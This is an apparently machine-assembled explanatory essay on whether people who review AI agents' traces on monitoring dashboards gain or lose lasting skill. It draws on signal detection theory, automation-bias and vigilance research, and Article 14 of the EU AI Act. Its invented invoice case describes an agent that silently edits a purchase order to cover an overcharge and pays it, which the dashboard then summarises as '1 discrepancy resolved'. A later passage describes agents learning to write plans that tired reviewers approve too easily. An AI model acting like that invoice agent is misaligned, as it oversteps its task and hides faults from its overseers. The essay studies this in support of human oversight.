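# Do people who oversee AI through monitoring dashboards gain lasting skill?

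## What a reviewer does at a dashboard and what lasting skill means

Many organisations that run AI systems have a person check what the systems do. That person usually works from a monitoring dashboard rather than watching the system directly. The dashboard gathers records of the system's behaviour and summarises, ranks or flags them. Here, a "reviewer" is anyone who judges whether an AI system's behaviour or output is acceptable and who can reject it, correct it or escalate it to someone with more authority.

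Whether this work builds lasting skill is an open question. Someone who has checked ten thousand runs of an AI system might have become a good judge of how such systems go wrong, or might only have become good at reading one display and struggle when it changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places such worries in decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It also describes the dilemma that using AI systems may erode the expertise people need to oversee them. Much of the evidence still comes from related work such as flying, endoscopy, code review and writing, and applying it to people who monitor dashboards requires an argument.

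### One run, from trace to escalation

In an invented case, a company gives an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) forty supplier invoices to check and pay. Thirty-nine match their purchase orders, but the fortieth is £900 too high. The agent has permission to edit order records, so it changes the purchase order to match the invoice and then pays it.

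A trace records each step the agent took, including its tool use and any reasoning text it produced. The trace includes the edit, perhaps at step 212 of 260. But it contains only what the logging software captured, so if the order system doesn't return the old amount, the reviewer finds a successful update and no sign that the amount used to be different. The reasoning text is also model output, and it may omit whatever actually led to the edit.

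Nobody reads 260 steps for each of a thousand runs, so a separate program summarizes them. The dashboard shows "40 invoices processed, 1 discrepancy resolved". This is accurate in a way, but a reviewer can't tell from it that "resolved" meant rewriting the record that should have exposed the overcharge.

The dashboard also shows flags, which software places on items it classifies as suspect. Suppose the flagging rules cover large payments, new bank details and access to personnel files. This run triggers none of them, so it appears without a flag, at position 740 in the list. The reviewer sees the position but probably not the rules, and can't tell from the missing flag whether the software checked the edit and passed it or had no rule about edits.

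The reviewer works down the list, reaches a row with no warning and approves the run. The log records only "approved", whether the reviewer read the whole trace or glanced at the row for a second. The reviewer doesn't find out that the decision was wrong unless an auditor finds the overcharge months later and someone tells the reviewer.

If the reviewer had caught the edit, they could have rejected the run, but they probably would have had to escalate to get the agent's permissions changed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people act on single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. When real-time overseers find a risk they can't deal with, they alert the developers. By then the invoice may be one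 incident in a weekly count, without the details that made it alarming, and the reviewer who reported it may never hear what the developers concluded.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task in which the overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. This works only if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. In the invoice case, the first condition failed because the decisive cue was in the trace but not on the screen. Skill at reading the screen would not have helped, although a habit of opening unflagged traces might have. The same group tried out its template for planning oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on agent traces, so applying it to them is an extension, though a natural one.

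### Finished work, live monitoring and single approvals

A reviewer's job differs depending on whether they check the invoice run after it has finished, while it is under way, or just before the agent edits the order. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues distinguish three similar jobs: approving an AI system's outputs, monitoring its decisions with the power to intervene, and examining an output after someone has contested it.

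A reviewer of finished work has the whole trace and, in principle, time to read it. By then any payment has been made, though it may be recoverable. Langer and colleagues note that review may cover every output or only samples. If 2% of runs are faulty, a random sample of fifty contains one faulty run on average, and roughly one sample in three contains none. A reviewer could therefore check many samples and get very little practice at recognising faults.

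A reviewer who watches live has a chance to stop the payment, so the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), regards real-time oversight as the most consequential stage. Live monitoring is also hard to sustain, because people tend to miss more the longer they monitor. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Gaube and colleagues count long passive monitoring among the things people do badly. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting agents.

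When a reviewer approves single actions, the agent stops and waits for permission. Here the reviewer would by default have seen a prompt to allow or refuse changing the purchase order from £8,100 to £9,000. The prompt may leave out the reason the change is wrong, which is in an invoice the agent opened many steps earlier. Langer and colleagues report a similar concern from a working group on self-driving fleets, in which vehicles call a remote overseer only in critical situations. The group wanted the overseer to receive the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the call and the possible courses of action before taking over. Approval prompts also repeat, and people may respond more weakly to the fiftieth than to the first, an effect called habituation.

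Real jobs mix these activities, but distinguishing them helps in judging which evidence applies. An experiment in which people watch a radar-like screen resembles live monitoring much more than it resembles unhurried reading of a finished trace.

### Measuring how well a reviewer judges

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of faulty items they reject, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they reject. Describing a reviewer's decisions requires both rates, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but also rejects every sound item.

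Signal detection theory combines them. Imagine that each run leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound runs scatter in a bell curve, and impressions of faulty runs scatter in a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

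The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound.

The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting. A common measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is higher for people more reluctant to reject. Telling a reviewer to be stricter should raise both hits and false alarms but leave d′ roughly unchanged.

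This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 runs, 20 are faulty, so the prevalence (the share of reviewed items that are faulty) is 2%. The dashboard flags 18 of the faulty runs and 49 of the 980 sound ones. A reviewer rejects every flagged run and accepts the rest, then later judges an equivalent batch with the flags hidden.

| Condition | Faulty runs rejected | Sound runs rejected | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
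|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the flags | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 90% | 5% | about 2.9 |
| Flags hidden | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 40% | 5% | about 1.4 |

The top row shows aided performance, which is how well the reviewer does with flags, summaries or advice on show. The bottom row shows unaided performance. The person is the same in both, so the gap comes from the display, and the figure of 2.9 measures the person and display together. In this case it effectively measures the display alone, because the reviewer copied the flags, which a three-line script could have done just as well.

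An aided score can show that a reviewer adds something. Suppose they open all 67 flagged runs and correctly clear 40 of the 49 sound ones. False alarms drop to 9 in 980 and d′ rises to about 3.6, higher than for the flags alone. The reviewer used real judgement, but only on runs that software had picked out. The score doesn't measure whether they could find the two faulty runs among the 933 without a flag.

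Simpler measures mislead here. A reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The hit rate alone can also mislead. Suppose our reviewer, uneasy without the flags, rejected 12 of the faulty runs and 196 of the sound ones. Hits would rise from 40% to 60% only because the reviewer was rejecting more of both kinds, and d′ would fall from 1.4 to about 1.1.

The d′ measure also has limits. Its formula assumes bell curves of equal width, and it counts a missed typing error the same as a missed fraud. Twenty faulty runs are also too few for a precise estimate, since catching 8 of them is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 20% to a little over 60%.

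### Three courses for unaided skill

If the reviewer keeps working with the flags for a year and the aided score stays at 2.9 throughout, their unaided skill could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The reviewer's unaided skill could have grown. Perhaps the flags drew attention to faults that the reviewer then learned to recognise, so that with flags hidden and the same 5% false-alarm rate they now catch 13 of 20 (d′ about 2.0). Their skill could also have stayed at 8 of 20 without anyone noticing, because the aided scores were good. Or it could have fallen to 5 of 20 (d′ about 1.0), which would be deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after a period of relying on automation. A lack of improvement is probably the bigger worry for a beginner, who has little skill to lose, while deskilling is the bigger worry for an experienced auditor. Theories of learning and attention address why a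 display might lead to one of these outcomes rather than another.

The obvious way to check for lasting skill is to test reviewers with flags, summaries and advice hidden. The test needs an earlier unaided score for comparison, because without one, a result of 8 out of 20 after a year could reflect a gain, a loss or no change. It also helps to have a comparison group that did the same work without flags, since scores would change somewhat even without a display as people practise and the AI systems they review change.

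A good unaided score on the last day of training may reflect cases still fresh in memory. A retention test repeats the unaided test after a delay, perhaps of weeks, to see what the reviewer kept. A transfer test uses kinds of error, or whole systems, that the reviewer did not see in training. Someone who has learned to look for edited purchase orders could pass the retention test and still miss an agent that splits one large payment into two to stay under a limit. The transfer test arguably matters most for AI oversight because new models replace old ones so often.

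Lasting skill means that a reviewer can still tell faulty items from sound ones after a delay, without help, even when the faults are unfamiliar. Measuring it requires items that the tester already knows to be faulty or sound. One source is planted errors, which are known faults placed among real items to see whether a reviewer catches them.

### Is skill part of effective oversight?

One might ask why any of this matters while the display works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a definition that sharpens the question. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met by that person's situation and character:

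- Causal power: the overseer can really change the system or its effects. The EDPS describes Polish job advisers who formally had authority to override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories, but whose local managers sometimes discouraged or forbade it.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
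- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for welfare repayments, the EDPS reports that performance targets pushed staff to put volume ahead of accuracy.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions, although they think a competent person is more likely to meet the conditions and an incompetent one may be unable to. It seems to follow that a reviewer with almost no unaided skill could count as effective, as long as the dashboard supplies the knowledge they lack. But when the flagging rules miss a new kind of fault, the reviewer lacks epistemic access to it unless they can find it some other way.

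Preselecting outputs for review, one of the design features that Sterz and colleagues recommend, creates the same tension. In their example, a hiring tool sets aside the applicants whom the AI system evaluated in an obviously fair way, so the overseer has fewer cases to review and more time for each. This is a sensible use of attention, but the overseer gets no practice on the cases set aside and depends on the tool having been right about them.

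### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, including, in the near-final text that Sterz and colleagues quote, understanding the system's capacities and limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping it. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the text calls automation bias.

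Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for trusting an automated recommendation, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. The invoice reviewer showed this bias if the phrase "1 discrepancy resolved" raised a doubt and the reviewer dismissed it because there was no flag. Complacency is a related term for checking an automated system less than its actual failures warrant. A reviewer who never opens an unflagged trace may be complacent, depending on how many faults the flags miss.

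Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place because automation bias is only one of many biases, and tiredness and poor motivation also matter. A plainer gap, for lasting skill, is that the clause concerns awareness, and a reviewer could know all about automation bias and still catch only 8 of 20 faults. None of the items in that paragraph requires measuring how well overseers judge when the aids are off.

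Article 14 also covers only reviewers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and scoring credit among the high-risk uses. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not qualify. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and having a human involved does not take it out of that class.

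These duties do not apply yet either. Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III. The date for high-risk systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

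## Theories of how aids build or weaken judgement

Under Article 14, overseers are meant to stay aware of automation bias, but a year of using a dashboard could also change how well they find faults without it. That skill might fade because the dashboard flags most faults for them, or grow because the flags show them faults worth studying. Researchers have proposed mechanisms for both effects. Several could operate in the same person at once, so it is useful to work out what each predicts about a reviewer's performance once the flags are hidden.

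### Skills that fade without use

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. This often means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. If operators only watch, their control skills deteriorate from disuse. A failure probably means something unusual has happened, so they face a harder job than normal with less skill than before.

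Her example is moving an industrial plant to a new setting. An experienced operator does this in a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings.

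People who read AI traces don't control a process by hand, so Bainbridge's points about knowledge matter more here than her points about manual skill. She held that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practice mostly doesn't stick. She also reported a concern that the operators who monitored plants in her day, having once run them by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. A company that turns its accounts clerks into invoice reviewers faces a similar problem, because the clerks can recognise a doctored purchase order but the people who replace them may know only the dashboard.

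Bainbridge also wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they took it in without thinking, since memory research suggested that people remember material better the more they have processed it for meaning. She offered this as speculation, and granted that such displays support fast reactions. Her concern might also apply to a summary like "1 discrepancy resolved", because reading it takes far less thought than working out from the trace what the agent did.

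In her account, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process, so the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training. By the same logic, a reviewer should keep their skill if they handle ten real faults a day but lose it if they meet one every few months. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

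*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, with no new experiment. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) later used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persisted. Such cases can show that the pattern is common, but measuring how fast a reviewer's skill fades requires a test.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

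Reviewers can also miss faults they are able to recognise. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explains both mainly through attention. When a person has several tasks at once, the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If the automated task gets less attention, the person checks it less and misses failures.

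In the reviewed studies, complacency appeared in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias produced errors of omission, where people missed what the aid did not flag, and errors of commission, where they followed wrong advice. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. If these findings hold for AI oversight, the awareness that Article 14 calls for will probably do little by itself.

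In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first time an aid goes wrong after a long period of working correctly. They distinguished automation bias, which they linked to incorrect advice, from complacency, which they linked to missing advice. On a dashboard, incorrect advice might be a reassuring summary of a faulty run, and missing advice would be a faulty run without a flag. A reviewer could question summaries well but never open an unflagged run, and a single overall score might hide that weakness.

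None of this implies that unaided skill has changed. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that removing the automation would also remove the bias and complacency, which leaves open what has happened to the person's skill. On the attention account alone, a reviewer who caught 8 of 20 faults without flags at the start of the year should still catch about 8 of 20 without them at the end. Skill would suffer only if paying less attention also gave the reviewer less practice, which then led to the loss of skill Bainbridge described.

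Busy reviewers may not always defer to the computer. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which people let a computer assign tasks when their load was light and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. Assigning tasks isn't the same as monitoring for faults, so this evidence is indirect.

### Help on every attempt

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter, psychologists who study movement, proposed the guidance hypothesis, which concerns feedback from outside the learner, such as a coach calling out where each shot landed. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, summarise the hypothesis as saying that this feedback helps when learners use it to reduce error but harms when they rely on it. A learner who hears the result of every attempt can correct the next one straight away, so practice scores rise. But the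 learner has little need to judge their own errors, and is left without a way to correct them when the feedback stops.

On the guidance hypothesis, the group with more frequent feedback should lead during practice and fall behind on a retention test. The hypothesis concerns relative frequency, which Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), in a review that pooled studies of reduced feedback, define in Salmoni and colleagues' words as the number of attempts with feedback divided by all attempts. If two reviewers each judge 200 runs, and one learns the right answer every time while the other learns it after 50 of them, the relative frequencies are 100% and 25%. The second reviewer should then do worse in training and may do better a month later.

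Winstein and colleagues tested physical guidance and knowledge of results, each at two relative frequencies, and reported support for the hypothesis. Physical guidance steers a movement while the learner makes it, whereas knowledge of results is information the learner gets afterwards about how it went. A dashboard flag is arguably closer to physical guidance, because it steers the reviewer before they decide, while an auditor's later verdict would be knowledge of results. In the invoice case, the reviewer was steered on every run and probably never found out whether their decisions were right, which looks like a poor way to learn.

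It is unclear how far the hypothesis applies to dashboards. It comes from research on motor skills, a field that Adams (1987) traces back about a century in *Historical Review and Appraisal of Research on the Learning, Retention, and Transfer*. Someone practising a movement repeats nearly the same action each time and can feel how it went, whereas a reviewer reads a different trace each time and cannot feel whether an approval was wrong. Reviewers might therefore need more outside feedback than people learning a motor skill.

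### Decline that the reviewer doesn't notice

Macnamara and colleagues argue that a surgeon who operates with an AI assistant may be out of practice without knowing it, unlike one who has stopped operating for two years. The assistant may now choose the technique or identify the anatomical landmarks, so the surgeon no longer uses that part of the skill. But the operations still go well, and the surgeon takes this as evidence of their own skill.

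Macnamara and colleagues build on research suggesting that mentally demanding skills decay more than physical ones. They cite tests of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, in which the pilots' manual control was rusty but largely intact, while their ability to keep track of the flight had declined much more. They expect AI assistants to cause more decay than autopilots because the assistants take over more of the thinking. This is an argument by analogy, as they acknowledge, since in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

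They describe a hypothetical experiment in which beginners who practise with a good AI assistant improve quickly and outperform those who practise alone. When the assistant is withdrawn, the assisted group may do worse, because its high scores had hidden how little it had learned. They suggest that learners might also have an "illusion of exploratory breadth", thinking they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the assistant offered. A reviewer who has seen only flagged faults could easily come to think there are no others.

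Experience is a weak check on this kind of overconfidence. According to Macnamara and colleagues, practice explains between 0 and 20% of the differences in people's performance, depending on the field. In complex tasks, people also start at different levels and learn at different rates. Having reviewed ten thousand runs is therefore weak evidence of a reviewer's skill. A better check would be to ask reviewers to predict their unaided score and then measure it.

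### How an aid could teach

The flags can threaten skill, but they may also help build it by showing reviewers more faults. Faults are rare, and people struggle to learn to recognise what they hardly ever see. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 runs were faulty. A reviewer who opened 67 runs at random would see one or two faulty ones, while a reviewer who opened the 67 flagged runs would see 18, about thirteen times as many for the same amount of reading.

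If a flag on a run also marked the suspicious step, the reviewer would see what the fault looked like in context. If they soon learned whether their decision was right, they could adjust what they looked for next time. After enough cases, they might notice a fault such as an edited purchase order before reading the flag. On this account, unaided skill should rise faster than in people who review the same number of runs without flags.

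Bainbridge's own premises support much of this, since she thought knowledge grows through use and feedback. Macnamara and colleagues also make an exception for educational aids, which they think are unlikely to hinder learning if the goal is for students to do the task independently. A dashboard, however, is usually meant to help people get through the queue.

The account depends on prompt feedback, though, which a flag doesn't provide. In the example, 49 of the 67 flags were mistaken, so a reviewer who treated every flag as a correct answer would learn the software's errors along with its successes. The practice is also narrow, and Bainbridge cites research by Duncan suggesting that simple recognition training does not prepare people for unknown faults. A reviewer taught by flags might therefore do well on a retention test but badly on a transfer test.

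### When it makes sense not to check

Suppose a reviewer stops opening most traces. The attention account treats this as a lapse, but it could also be a sensible use of time. Checking an item pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of a miss > cost of checking

Suppose a check costs $3 of the reviewer's time, a missed error costs $500, and a reviewer who checks has a 50% chance of catching an error. If 2% of items contain errors, the average check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5, so checking is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 1.2%. At 1%, for example, the average check saves only $2.50.

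Whether skipping the checks counts as complacency therefore depends on the error rate. A reviewer who skips them is complacent at 2% and sensible at 1%, though their behaviour looks the same in both cases. Flags make complacency and good sense even harder to tell apart. Of the 933 unflagged runs in the earlier example, 2 were faulty, so checking one saves about 54 cents on average, while checking a flagged run saves about $67. A reviewer who opens only flagged runs may be biased towards the flags or may have worked out where the faults are.

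There is evidence that people sometimes check automation too little. Macnamara and colleagues report that, at least under high workload, automation starts to hurt performance when its accuracy falls below around 70%, and that some users kept relying on systems so poor that they would have done better alone.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that reviewers learn the error rate by checking. If an update to the AI system raised the number of unflagged faults from 2 to 12, checking unflagged runs would become worthwhile, but a reviewer who had stopped opening them would have no way to know. Another omission is that a missed fault usually harms the company or its customers, while the reviewer does the checking.

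The theory of rational checking treats the chance of catching an error as fixed, but that chance depends on the reviewer's skill. A reviewer who has improved to catching 13 of 20 faults saves $3.25 per check at a 1% error rate, so checking now pays at a rate where it didn't before. One who has slipped to 5 of 20 saves only $2.50 per check at a 2% error rate, so checking no longer pays even at that higher rate. A reviewer could reasonably choose to check less, lose skill through lack of practice, and then have even more reason not to check. Rational checking therefore does not directly predict what happens to unaided skill, but it is compatible with deskilling.

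### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms into the stronger claim that "Oversight degrades the overseer." It argues that as agents do more, people have fewer chances to look for evidence and question what they find. Their critical thinking and domain knowledge weaken, they lose track of what the agent is doing, and they approve its actions too easily. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn to produce confident, skimmable plans that tired people approve, which would weaken oversight further.

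Theirs is a position paper, which argues for a view and reports no new measurements, so its support has to come from the studies it cites. Few of those are about overseers:

- An observational study at several medical centres looked at endoscopists after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. These were doctors doing their own procedures with help, and an observational study can't rule out other changes over the same period.
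- An experiment on essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. The writers weren't reviewing anyone's work, and brain connectivity isn't a score for catching errors.
- A systematic review covered students who over-relied on AI dialogue systems.
- A study of experienced software developers who oversee coding agents comes closest. It found shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. That describes how people oversee agents now, and doesn't show that they were once better at it.

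Some of the evidence is even weaker. Mitchell and colleagues claim that users offload demanding tasks and then judge situations less well, citing one newsletter post by a former user of AI scribes. Their account of how dull oversight becomes draws on a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. These are reasonable sources for what the work feels like, but they can't establish that people lose ability.

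The claim that overseeing AI weakens oversight skills is an inference from the finding that using AI can weaken skills. Mitchell and colleagues support it partly by pointing out that the user of an agent is now often its overseer too. This is a fair point about a programmer who approves a coding agent's actions. It applies less well to someone whose whole job is reviewing traces, because that person isn't handing over work they used to do. None of the studies, as the paper describes them, tested overseers of AI agents unaided before and after a period of oversight.

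Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first point is good, but it shows that the task is harder, not that people get worse at it. For evidence of actual decline, they rely on self-reports and the essay-writing experiment.

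Their recommendations suggest a more moderate position than the slogan. They want reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, practise regularly without AI, and face planted errors. These measures make sense only if people can oversee AI without losing their skill. They argue most carefully that current ways of building and deploying agents are bad for oversight, and the evidence supports that claim better than the slogan.

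They also suggest watching for a decline in how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent, as a sign of growing acquiescence. Disagreement would also decline if the agent had improved and the reviewer had noticed. Telling these explanations apart requires an independent measure of the agent's error rate.

### Observations that would favour each account

Most of the theories can explain a reviewer who performs well with the flags on but misses faults without them. The observations below would better distinguish between the theories.

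| Account | Prediction for unaided skill | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse (Bainbridge) | Falls when reviewers rarely have to judge for themselves | Reviewers who meet few real faults lose d′, while those who handle faults daily keep it |
| Attention (Parasuraman and Manzey) | Unchanged, unless reduced attention also cuts practice | Reviewers miss unflagged faults when other tasks compete, but match their old unaided score once the flags are hidden |
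| Guidance (Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter) | Lower after constant help than after occasional help | Reviewers with constant help lead during practice and trail on a retention test |
| Unnoticed decay (Macnamara and colleagues) | Falls while aided scores stay high | Reviewers' predictions of their unaided score stay high as the score itself drops |
| Teaching by the aid | Rises, at least for the kinds of fault the aid flags | Reviewers who trained with flags and prompt feedback beat an unflagged group on a retention test |
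| Rational checking | No direct prediction | Reviewers check more when error rates or the cost of a miss go up, and less when they go down |
| Oversight degrades the overseer (Mitchell and colleagues) | Falls as a result of overseeing agents | Overseers of agents lose unaided skill over time, and similar people doing the same work without agents do not |

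## Laboratory experiments on long periods of monitoring

Laboratory studies of monitoring usually last minutes or hours, so they test the attention account much better than the disuse account. They can show that people miss more faults the longer they monitor, or when faults are rare. But a reviewer who misses faults in the afternoon and catches them again the next morning hasn't lost any skill, so most of this research is only indirect evidence about lasting skill. Two experiments give more direct evidence, because the researchers changed people's experience of an automated system and then measured how well they monitored it.

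### Mackworth's clock test

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a 6-inch pointer travel around a plain white surface, moving the same distance every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its 1,200 movements.

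Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. They missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes. Those who kept watching didn't improve, but those who took the break recovered fully. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reproduces curves of such declines from three early laboratories. In two of the curves, detection fell from roughly 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

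In another condition, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Shalev describes the message as motivating, but Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement to the interruption, because Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If they are right, telling dashboard reviewers to stay alert will probably achieve little.

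Mackworth also found that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Most dashboard reviewers get little feedback, and the reviewer in the invoice case got none.

Participants recovered fully after a break, which shows that they still knew what a skip looked like, so the vigilance decrement is different from deskilling. Teichner (1972) compared 37 vigilance studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people detected signals at the start. A reviewer who starts the shift with better judgement will probably still perform better at the end of it.

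### Sensitivity or criterion?

People may detect fewer targets over time either because their sensitivity (d′) falls or because their criterion becomes stricter. In 1963, two research teams applied signal detection theory to this question. Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965 with flashes every 3.5 seconds, some slightly brighter than the rest, and again found no fall in d′.

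People might adopt a stricter criterion because they learn how rare targets are. On one account that Klein and Feltmate review, people start out expecting more targets than there are, then respond less often to match what they see. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. A reviewer who rejects fewer runs in the afternoon may therefore have learned, correctly, that faults are rare. However, they also approve more of the faulty runs they find only slightly suspicious.

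In 1979 Parasuraman proposed that d′ falls too, but only if events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, participants heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute over three 15-minute blocks. When the target was a slightly louder tone, they had to remember how loud a normal one was, and their d′ fell only at the faster rate. It did not fall at either rate when they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which they didn't have to compare with anything in memory.

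Later evidence made the fall in sensitivity (d′) look more general. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity dropped in most of them, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. Tasks that used letters or digits are closer to reading a trace than tasks that used flashes and tones. In 30 conditions with letters or digits, where the symbols came quickly but people didn't have to remember a standard, the average effect was 0.47.

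Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses were artefacts of having too few false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 3.0 judges 100 sound runs and 100 faulty ones in each half of a shift. In the first half they reject 75 of the faulty runs and one sound run. In the second half they are more reluctant to reject runs, so they catch only 50 of the faulty ones. If d′ hasn't changed, their true false-alarm rate is now about 0.1%, so they will most likely reject no sound runs. A false-alarm rate of zero has no z value, so analysts often substitute half an error. The formula then gives a d′ of about 2.6, and the reviewer appears to have lost sensitivity.

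To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for animals without four legs, which made false alarms more common. When they compared only those words with the targets, people became less willing to respond over time (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell the two apart (d′) did not fall.

Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, objected to the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate partly side with them. They accept that floor effects can produce a false decline, but think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature and went too far in dismissing sensitivity losses generally. Simulations have also found that floor effects distort some measures of sensitivity much less than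 others.

### Lapses of attention

People may also stop attending for a while, as Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963. Such lapses distort standard signal detection measures. A reviewer who rejects 90% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones when attending has a d′ of about 2.9. If their mind wanders for a third of the shift and they approve everything during that time, the rates fall to 60% and 3.3%. The calculated d′ then falls to about 2.1 and the criterion rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though the reviewer's judgement when attending hasn't changed.

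Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the strength of the targets and plotting how often people respond at each strength, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. The curve gets shallower if people become less sensitive, and shifts sideways if they want more evidence before responding. If their attention sometimes lapses, they miss some of even the most obvious targets, so the top of the curve no longer reaches 100%.

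McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves for the first and last blocks of a visual task with 99 young adults. They found evidence for a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses in the last block. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the same method to existing data from 553 people on a different task. They found robust changes in the criterion and in lapses, but not in sensitivity. They suspect that McCarley and Yamani's participants gradually forgot the standard they were comparing against.

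Other studies have mostly agreed with them about sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only weak evidence for lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

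A newer approach is to model how people produce their responses and fit the model to the data. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* uses a model in which observers compare what they see with a cutoff when they are attentive and guess when they are not. In the fitted model, detection fell because the cutoff became stricter, attention lapsed more often and people changed how they guessed.

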